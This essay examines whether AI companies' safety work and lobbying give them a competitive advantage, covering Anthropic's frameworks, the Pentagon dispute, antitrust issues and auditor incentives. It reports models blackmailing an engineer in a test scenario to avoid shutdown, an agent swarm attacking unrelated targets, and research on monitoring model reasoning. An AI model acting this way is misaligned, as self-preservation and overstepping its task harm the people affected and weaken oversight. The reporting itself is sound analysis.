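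In September Anthropic announced a compromise it had developed with more than 100 customers and three large cloud companies. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the customer also holds the encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse. This monitoring gives customers some protection too, because it can reveal that somebody has stolen their login details.

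Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention until the system is ready. Anthropic seems to have relaxed a safeguard for them before it had a replacement, which suggests that customers put considerable pressure on it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticizes Anthropic for concentrating on future catastrophes and neglecting present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, the company has put its effort into the work that customers are least likely to reward, which would be surprising if its safety research were purely commercial. However, warnings about catastrophe can also advertise a product's power, so they may help sales even if the research behind them does not.

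### What companies publish and what they keep

Competitors can freely use some of the research that customers should care about. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced such behaviour. The researchers first had Claude write thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided doing anything wrong. Misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well.

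A much smaller and quite different set of examples worked better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. With 3 million tokens (pieces of words), this set matched the results of 85 million tokens of scenarios and produced a model that behaved better on a broader assessment. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

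Competitors could copy most of this with a capable model, a constitution of their own and a few million tokens of text. Kutasov and colleagues list the steps in order and include some of the instructions they used to get better responses. They hope other leading developers will apply similar techniques, but warn that details they haven't documented may matter and that other companies' models may respond differently. Anthropic has also tested a related method on open-weight models and released the results for download.

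A business that lets an AI agent read its email would presumably pay to avoid being blackmailed by it. But if every developer adopts a method that prevents this, customers get the benefit whichever model they buy, so the research doesn't give the company that did it a moat.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety research. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in November 2026, examines how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in its initial training. Any developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning can use that finding. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for examining the inner workings of its open-weight Gemma models.

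Companies are more secretive about how they build their best models, and this can include how they make them safe. OpenAI left the training method and data out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The next year it hid the full written reasoning of its o1 model from users, and said it did so because of user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the reasoning. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

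The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some research for competitive reasons. According to one account in the article, DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, although a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

None of these examples clearly shows a company withholding a technique that would have made competitors' models safer. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders rarely learn about research that a company decides not to publish. Some secrecy also has a good safety reason. Publishing exactly how a weapons filter works would help competitors build one, but it would also help attackers get around it.

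### What business customers pay for

Anthropic presents itself to investors as committed to safety, and its prospectus says its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with that commitment. But according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also tells investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence. It adds that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the document to play down how much it would pay for safety, as one might expect from a company asking investors for money.

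Some of the prospectus's most concrete claims for customers are about price and performance. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic also had 11,900 customers above $100,000. Those customers may have cared about safety, but the figure doesn't show why they chose Claude.

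inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's article, makes a much bolder claim. It says that Anthropic's governance and its steady publication of safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The article offers no comparison that separates safety from the quality of the model, and including defence is odd when the Pentagon had barred its contractors from using Claude.

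The article also cites "independent" survey data giving Claude 42–54% of business coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI. These figures match ones that Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published in 2025. They might still be accurate, but they measure only which models programmers use, not why they use them.

The evidence that buyers worry about cost is better. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported AI cost savings below 10%. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) describes a financial technology company that used 60% of its annual budget in the first three months of a contract for a frontier model. Morgan has an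 interest in such stories because his company helps customers run open-weight models. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that spending per employee also dipped in August in data from Ramp.

Customers who worry about cost might still pay something extra for safety. A cloud company could test this with an experiment like the one on plywood at Home Depot. It could offer the same model in two versions, one with stronger independent safety ratings, and vary the price difference. This would show what customers choose, without relying on survey answers.

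Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the company's reputation for safety accounted for even 1% of that, it would be worth $168 million for the quarter. But revenue grew by 45% over the quarter, so an effect that small would be impossible to see in the totals.

### What a reputation for safety can cost

The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's limits is far easier to document than any customer's enthusiasm for them. During the dispute over the limits, the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which meant the Pentagon's contractors could no longer use Claude. Officials have rarely used that label against American companies, according to the commentary *AI, at a Crossroads*.

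The harm to Anthropic therefore goes beyond the lost Pentagon contract. A manufacturer that sells mostly to airlines but also makes parts for fighter jets might find it simpler to drop Claude throughout the company. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay buying, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

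The courts have disagreed about the designation. Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic also warned that its positions on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". According to Stanciuc, the company fears investigations, enforcement that similar competitors escape, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. If this happened, its reputation would raise its own costs but not its competitors', the opposite of what a company seeking a moat would want.

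Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that something will happen. The Pentagon dispute deserves more weight because it had already happened.

However, the dispute arose from Anthropic's contract terms, not its research. A company could publish the same experiments on blackmail, accept the Pentagon's terms and keep the business. The case shows that public limits on how customers use a model can be expensive, but it doesn't show whether safety research is profitable.

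### Caution or scarcity in the release of Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have been cautious, commercially clever or both. Caution would make sense because a model good at exploiting software flaws is dangerous if criminals get it before anyone has repaired the flaws. The organisations with early access were members of a programme called Project Glasswing. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Kovar (2026) interviewed the head of one member, the data-security company Cohesity, who said the company would use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in its own code and fix them.

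But restricting a product can also make it more desirable. Cohesity planned to use models from OpenAI and Google for the same work, but to give Mythos priority. Early access could help Anthropic win large customers and persuade everyone else that its technology is ahead. Dotan and colleagues note the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling cyber-defence tools when their own models have added to the danger.

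Anthropic may also have been short of computing capacity. Mills reports that the company admitted to investors that it had underestimated how much it would need. If it couldn't have served many more customers anyway, it lost little by restricting access. There is no direct evidence that a shortage influenced the decision about Mythos.

Epoch AI's June review partly supports the case for caution. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic did not invent the danger, though some of what people believe about it may go beyond the evidence. The finding can't settle Anthropic's motive, because a real advance also makes scarce access more valuable.

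On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The cautious interpretation is that the company had used the preceding two months to build those safeguards while Glasswing members repaired their software, and the commercial one is that it had enjoyed two months of publicity and was ready to sell to everyone. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that three days later the federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models. By September the company was offering Fable 5 to business customers again.

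More information about Glasswing would help. If its members fixed many serious flaws before June and paid little for access, the restriction probably protected the public. If they fixed few and signed large contracts, it looks more like a sales campaign. They may well have fixed many flaws and also signed large contracts, in which case Anthropic reduced the risk and made money by doing so.

### How long an advantage can last

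Open-weight models limit how long any company can profit from being ahead. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used benchmark scores to compare them with the best closed models sold to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trailed the leading ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. If that holds, a company that releases a model with a dangerous new ability in April can expect anyone to be able to download a similar one by about November. The gap limits both how long the company keeps its advantage and how long defenders have to prepare.

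These figures measure ability, and an open-weight developer can catch up in ability without catching up in safety. Open-weight models did worst in the tracker of agents' behaviour that Whitehead described, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. A hospital might therefore stay with a closed model even when a free one is almost as capable. But a customer who mainly wants to spend less, or finds the safeguards a nuisance, can switch to an open-weight model that is only a few months behind.

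Published training methods give a company no lasting advantage over its competitors. Tests for dangerous abilities don't either, unless a customer or a law requires them. Interpretability research might, but there is no clear sign yet that it has given Anthropic the advantage Amodei hoped for. A trusted name is harder to copy than a paper, but nobody has shown how much Anthropic's name adds to its sales. The company has also lost government business because of its public positions.

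The monitoring system that Anthropic designed with its customers may be the best candidate for a moat. A competitor would need its own arrangements with the cloud companies and would have to persuade each customer's security department to approve them. Customers who had already installed one system might not want to repeat the process. But Anthropic planned to introduce its system only in phases, starting in autumn 2026, and OpenAI or Google could offer something similar before many customers depend on it.

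## Lobbying and court records: whether AI safety rules would burden rivals more

Safety research that competitors can copy gives a company no lasting advantage, but a law that makes every developer pay for safety work might. Much of the debate over whether AI companies want such a law concerns the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June as a model for federal legislation.

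### What Anthropic proposed

The framework would apply to companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with no sales could therefore be covered if its research budget were large enough.

Covered companies would have to:

- test their models for four dangers, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse
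- publish a safety framework, certify every year that they follow it, and report on their risks every six months
- tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days
- protect their models from theft
- regularly engage an outside evaluator, starting within six months of the law's passage

The evaluator would see the company's unredacted reports and most capable models, and could publish its disagreements with the company. Anthropic acknowledges that there are not yet enough mature organisations to do this work.

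Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers legislators several options. A government agency could act if a company failed to publish its reports, used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies in court.

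### Whether the rules would stop a well-funded challenger

Provos accepts that the thresholds spare small labs, but the rules take effect once a start-up has enough money to threaten the leading companies. The spending test could catch a new lab before it has any revenue to pay for lawyers and evaluators. Anthropic also suggests that a test of models' abilities might eventually replace the computing threshold, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Provos concludes that the rules are designed to cover more companies over time.

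His argument also draws on Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which separated the safeguards the company would adopt alone from those it wanted the whole industry to adopt. A federal law could enforce the industry-wide safeguards. Anthropic could then keep building larger models while its rivals complied with rules based on a safety programme Anthropic already had.

Provos thinks the threat to Anthropic is cheap models. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. The Chinese company Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Provos had used to carry out a complete software exploit. If a rule delayed or excluded such models, customers would have to keep paying the higher prices.

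The thresholds weaken this part of the argument. As Provos acknowledges, they may not cover GLM or the Kimi models, so the cheapest competitors could avoid costs that Anthropic would have to pay. A test of abilities might close that gap, but only if it also replaced the financial thresholds, and Anthropic has not proposed replacing them.

Anthropic's reply is that small firms are exempt. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $1 billion a year in research spending. WIRED noted that a competitive model now costs billions of dollars to develop, so a handful of start-ups arguably could. Both can be right, since the typical start-up will not spend that much and the few that might are the ones Provos has in mind.

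Anthropic does not appear to have chosen the thresholds to catch more challengers. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave $100 million in annual revenue as an example of a possible cutoff. The new framework uses $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a House draft with the same cutoff, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

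Anthropic would also bear some of the costs. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so Anthropic would pay far more than a new lab for the same violation. A court order to stop releasing models would be especially expensive for a company that depends on selling the best one. OpenAI and Google also have large safety teams, so the rules would give Anthropic little advantage over its strongest competitors.

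A shortage of evaluators could hinder a new lab more than the fees. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, while a challenger that crossed the threshold might have to find one when all the qualified organisations were busy. Anthropic has suggested public funding, a government evaluator and random assignment, which would reduce this problem, but legislators could pass the requirement without them.

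The framework's provision on distillation attacks, which Provos does not discuss, may be the part that would most directly protect Anthropic's lead. It would give developers official channels for warning the government and one another about these attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. The public has a reason to want distillation prevented, because it can copy a dangerous model without its safeguards. But distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for rivals to catch up, and any success in stopping it would make Anthropic's models harder to copy.

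### The danger the rules address

Even a rule that holds rivals back may be worth having if the danger is large enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

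Provos doubts that controlling the release of models would prevent such harm. Criminals can already get models that find software flaws, and better security can stop an attack whichever model they use. For biology, he cites an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use leading AI models, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But the models dated from mid-2025, and their users got further on some intermediate steps.

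His objection is stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control. A criminal who cannot use Claude can download another model, but a developer's own agents can misbehave before anyone outside the company has access to them. Anthropic's risk reports would cover models that companies use internally, and an evaluator could examine those models inside the company. That check would still serve a purpose even though open-weight models are available from abroad.

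### The missing cost figures

In the simplest two-firm model, an incumbent gains from a rule only if its rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. To apply that condition here, an economist would need to know how much the rule adds to each company's cost of serving a customer, beyond what the company would have spent anyway. If Anthropic already did everything the law required, its added cost would be zero, and any increase for a rival would meet the condition.

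Most of the obligations are closer to fixed costs. Assessing them requires different figures, namely a newly covered company's yearly spending on staff, evaluators and security, and the profit it could expect if it stayed in the market. It would also help to know how long an evaluation takes, because a delay could cost more than the evaluator's fee.

Neither Anthropic, in its list of developers' obligations, nor Provos gives any of these figures. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its AI Act would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000–7,500. That estimate covered products such as recruitment software, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model for biological risks.

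If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget, or 4% of the revenue of a lab that earns $500 million. Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. The burden would be very uneven, but a lab that can raise $1 billion a year would probably not give up over an extra 2%. It might if compliance cost $300 million a year. Provos's argument depends on a cost closer to $300 million, and he has not shown that it would be that high.

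### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates complained that the bill was too weak, whereas one would expect a demanding bill if Anthropic were trying to burden rivals.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill was weaker than Anthropic's published framework in several ways.

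| | June framework | Leaked bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government should publish standards and explore licensing | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including temporary orders before a court rules | Only after a court finds an imminent risk |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
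| Later changes | Agency reviews who is covered every year and may update guidance | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or safe models |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. That act also required outside evaluators, but did not let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim added that Anthropic's bill required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not the harm from leaving the model available. He praised the bill's provisions on security and on automated AI research.

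These features fit poorly with a simple moat explanation, because Anthropic would be giving up much of the advantage that Provos thinks it wants. A company that wanted to keep challengers out would ask for strict licensing of evaluators, which would make it hard for a new lab to find an approved one. Under the leaked bill, a new lab could hire the cheapest evaluator. The bill would also make it hard to block a model, which would protect every developer, including one that had spent very little on safety.

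Fear of the government explains more of the bill. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June the government had forced Anthropic's two best models offline. That gave the company an obvious reason to want any future suspension to require a judge's approval. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worried more about rules against itself than about whether the government could control everyone.

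The bill would also have replaced state laws that might become stricter. Lawyers call this preemption, a term economists use for improving voluntarily so that no law passes. Both kinds of preemption benefit the whole industry, so neither protects Anthropic from OpenAI or a new lab.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be too high to meet in an emergency. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects most of it. He argues that the government should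 be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes cannot be undone.

In November, Amodei (2026) went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would place evaluators inside the companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development. The effect on rivals would depend on how legislators wrote the speed limit. A cap on how capable any model may be would restrain the leader first and let others catch up. A cap on how quickly a company may improve its models could instead protect whichever company was ahead when the law passed, by stopping challengers from ever catching up.

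### What other companies and investors asked for

OpenAI made its federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure a model's risks. Under this proposal, a federal body would evaluate models but could not block their release. Such a law would be fairly cheap for both OpenAI and its rivals.

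In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for something closer to a moat. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's. In its advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson later said the company did not want to stop people using models like DeepSeek, and was proposing conditions under which countries could buy American computing power.

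A ban of that kind would raise the costs of particular rivals but not OpenAI's, so it would easily meet the twofold condition. The same is true of limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei supports. Many officials with no stake in an AI company accept the security arguments for both measures. But these requests are better examples than the testing rules of AI companies seeking rules that would burden rivals more than themselves.

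In its 2025 advice to the administration, Google also asked for a federal law in place of varying state ones. It opposed making developers responsible for what customers did with their models, and warned that export controls could put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Meta, which had given away the weights of its main models, refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta also set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

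The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for years that safety laws would entrench big companies and hurt what it calls "little tech". In August 2025 the firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict state rules. Andreessen Horowitz may be sincerely worried about start-ups, but it has also invested in developers that such rules could cover, including xAI.

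In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. It also urged states to go beyond the disclosure laws they had passed in 2025, according to WIRED. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split with other large technology companies over a bill that would require outside evaluations every four months.

Most of the leading AI companies have asked for one light federal law or no law. If safety laws mainly protected these companies, more of them would probably campaign for such laws. Google and Meta could afford evaluators at least as easily as Anthropic, so they presumably expect the delays and lost freedom from strict rules to hurt them more than having fewer competitors would help. They could be wrong, as the large technology companies that opposed the GDPR may have been.

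CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. This could have happened because companies weakened the rules, because they wanted to make their own practices compulsory for others, or because legislators copied what they knew was feasible.

### Studies of regulatory capture

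Critics often use "regulatory capture" to mean that a company has obtained rules that hurt its competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. But companies can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do nothing.

Experts who follow AI policy worry more about this second kind. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

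Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no public record, such as an official adopting a company's view of which risks matter, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether it changed a law. Only 17 people were interviewed, so replacing a few of them could have changed the counts. The interviews also took place before Anthropic's 2026 proposals, so the experts were not judging those.

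A study from May 2026 instead counted instances of capture and found 249 in 100 articles. Counting makes the judgements easier to check, and a large collection can show which tactics writers report most often. But the total depends on which articles the researchers chose and what they counted as capture. Several articles may describe the same event, and a company's public campaign is more likely to be reported than a private meeting. The total also cannot show how often lobbying succeeds without a count of the times it failed.

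Metcalf argued in 2025 that safety rules are especially open to capture, and there are good reasons to think so. The companies have most of the expertise, and only they have full access to their models, so regulators depend on them to explain the danger. Catastrophes are also rare, so a useless rule could remain in force for years without anyone noticing. These are reasons to look for capture in safety rules, but showing that it has occurred requires evidence about a particular rule.

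The same weaknesses would help a company that wanted no rule. It could use its expertise to assure officials that the danger was small, and the absence of a catastrophe would seem to confirm this. A regulator's dependence on the industry can lead to rules that protect incumbents or to rules that protect nobody.

A better test would trace individual provisions from a company's proposal into law and measure what each cost different firms. If a provision came from Anthropic, cost it little, kept a challenger out and caught no dangerous models, the case for capture would be strong. The leaked bill would help such a study because it shows what the company asked for in private.

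### When joint safety work becomes an illegal agreement

Companies can also agree to restrain themselves without a new law. In the two-firm market used earlier, each firm makes 26.7 units and earns 711. If the firms agree to make 20 units each, the price rises from 46.7 to 60 and each earns 800. Customers lose about 622, while the firms together gain about 178. The agreement would therefore be worthwhile only if it prevented more than about 444 in external harm.

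Antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits of most other cooperation against its harms.

Much safety cooperation is far from an agreement to limit output. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how attackers got around a filter, both can still sell as much as they like. A shared minimum standard for testing carries more legal risk because it can exclude a rival. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to exempt steel producers from antitrust law after they had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic electrical conduit out of an influential building code. A promise by several companies not to train a model above a certain size before a certain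 date comes closest to an agreement to limit output.

A good motive may not legally justify a rule that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

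Companies can also use cooperation on safety to hide an agreement to do less about it. In 1969 the US government accused the leading American car makers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay introducing the controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a paid subscription. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the competitive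 pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs will need to prove that the companies made an agreement with one another and that subscribers lost something as a result. Four executives can support the same essay without promising to do anything, and courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement. In the reply Huamani quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not promise to delay a model.

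Antitrust law does not prohibit a company from slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation. American courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims, even when a company seeks a law to hurt its competitors. If Provos is right about Anthropic's motives, the company could lawfully lobby for a rule that shuts out a challenger, but could be taken to court over a private agreement to protect the public.

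### The waiver Amodei asked for

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the companies needed to wait for a waiver before starting work.

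Opponents of an exemption distrust the companies that would benefit from it. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

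Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It would remove the main obstacle to slowing down, which is the fear of losing customers to a company that doesn't. But it could also let the leader keep its position without having to defend it, and customers might wait longer for better or cheaper models.

But a slowdown among only the four defendants would make a poor moat. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, so a six-month pause would give its developer time to catch up. The companies would need a law or treaty to bind other developers, which may be why Amodei also calls for coordination between governments.

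Policymakers have alternatives to a broad antitrust exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that they already have the tools to reassure labs that fear liability. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, which could settle doubts about sharing information on attacks. However, Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause.

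The Justice Department's assurance would not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, so only Congress could reliably protect the companies from another like it. Congress could limit that protection to agreements that a regulator had approved and published, so outsiders could see whether the companies were sharing safety methods or dividing up the market.

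## How to tell risk reduction from signalling

Executives who meet to share safety methods may also hope to keep a challenger out of the market. Outsiders can rarely tell which aim mattered more, but they don't need to know this to judge the result. For example, DuPont stood to gain from the end of CFCs, and ending their use still helped the ozone layer.

Restraint can even work because of self-interest. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes how lobster fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia lowered their own catch limits. This left more lobsters to breed, and the fishermen earned more money for less work. The article also mentions voluntary programmes that seem to have achieved little despite their founders' good intentions.

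Motive helps predict what a firm will do when its incentives change, because a firm that is careful only while care is profitable will probably stop when it isn't. But a sincere chief executive can resign or lose an argument with investors, so a promise is safer if it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

Andrew King's article finds that effective programmes punish members that break the rules and have someone impartial check compliance. King thought Responsible Care had improved after it added outside audits, but later studies found no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. In most auditing systems the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and an experiment in India shows that this can matter a lot.

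### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants hired the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes there:

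1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The other plants kept paying their own auditors, an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

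The colleges also checked a sample of these plants. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of the plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of cases, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them.

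About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

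The researchers made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The regulator's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants, so a bad report could be very expensive. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

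The experiment supports the random assignment of evaluators that Anthropic suggested in its June framework, and it gives reason for concern about the leaked bill, under which evaluators would certify themselves. The comparison is limited because honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas chemists who sample the same chimney can expect similar readings.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

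An honest auditor can establish whether a company kept its promise, but the company also needs a reason to keep it. A promise is informative only if it is worth making for a careful firm but too costly for a careless one. Quek (2020) distinguished four kinds of signalling cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

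| Kind of cost | When the company pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a large facility for testing models |
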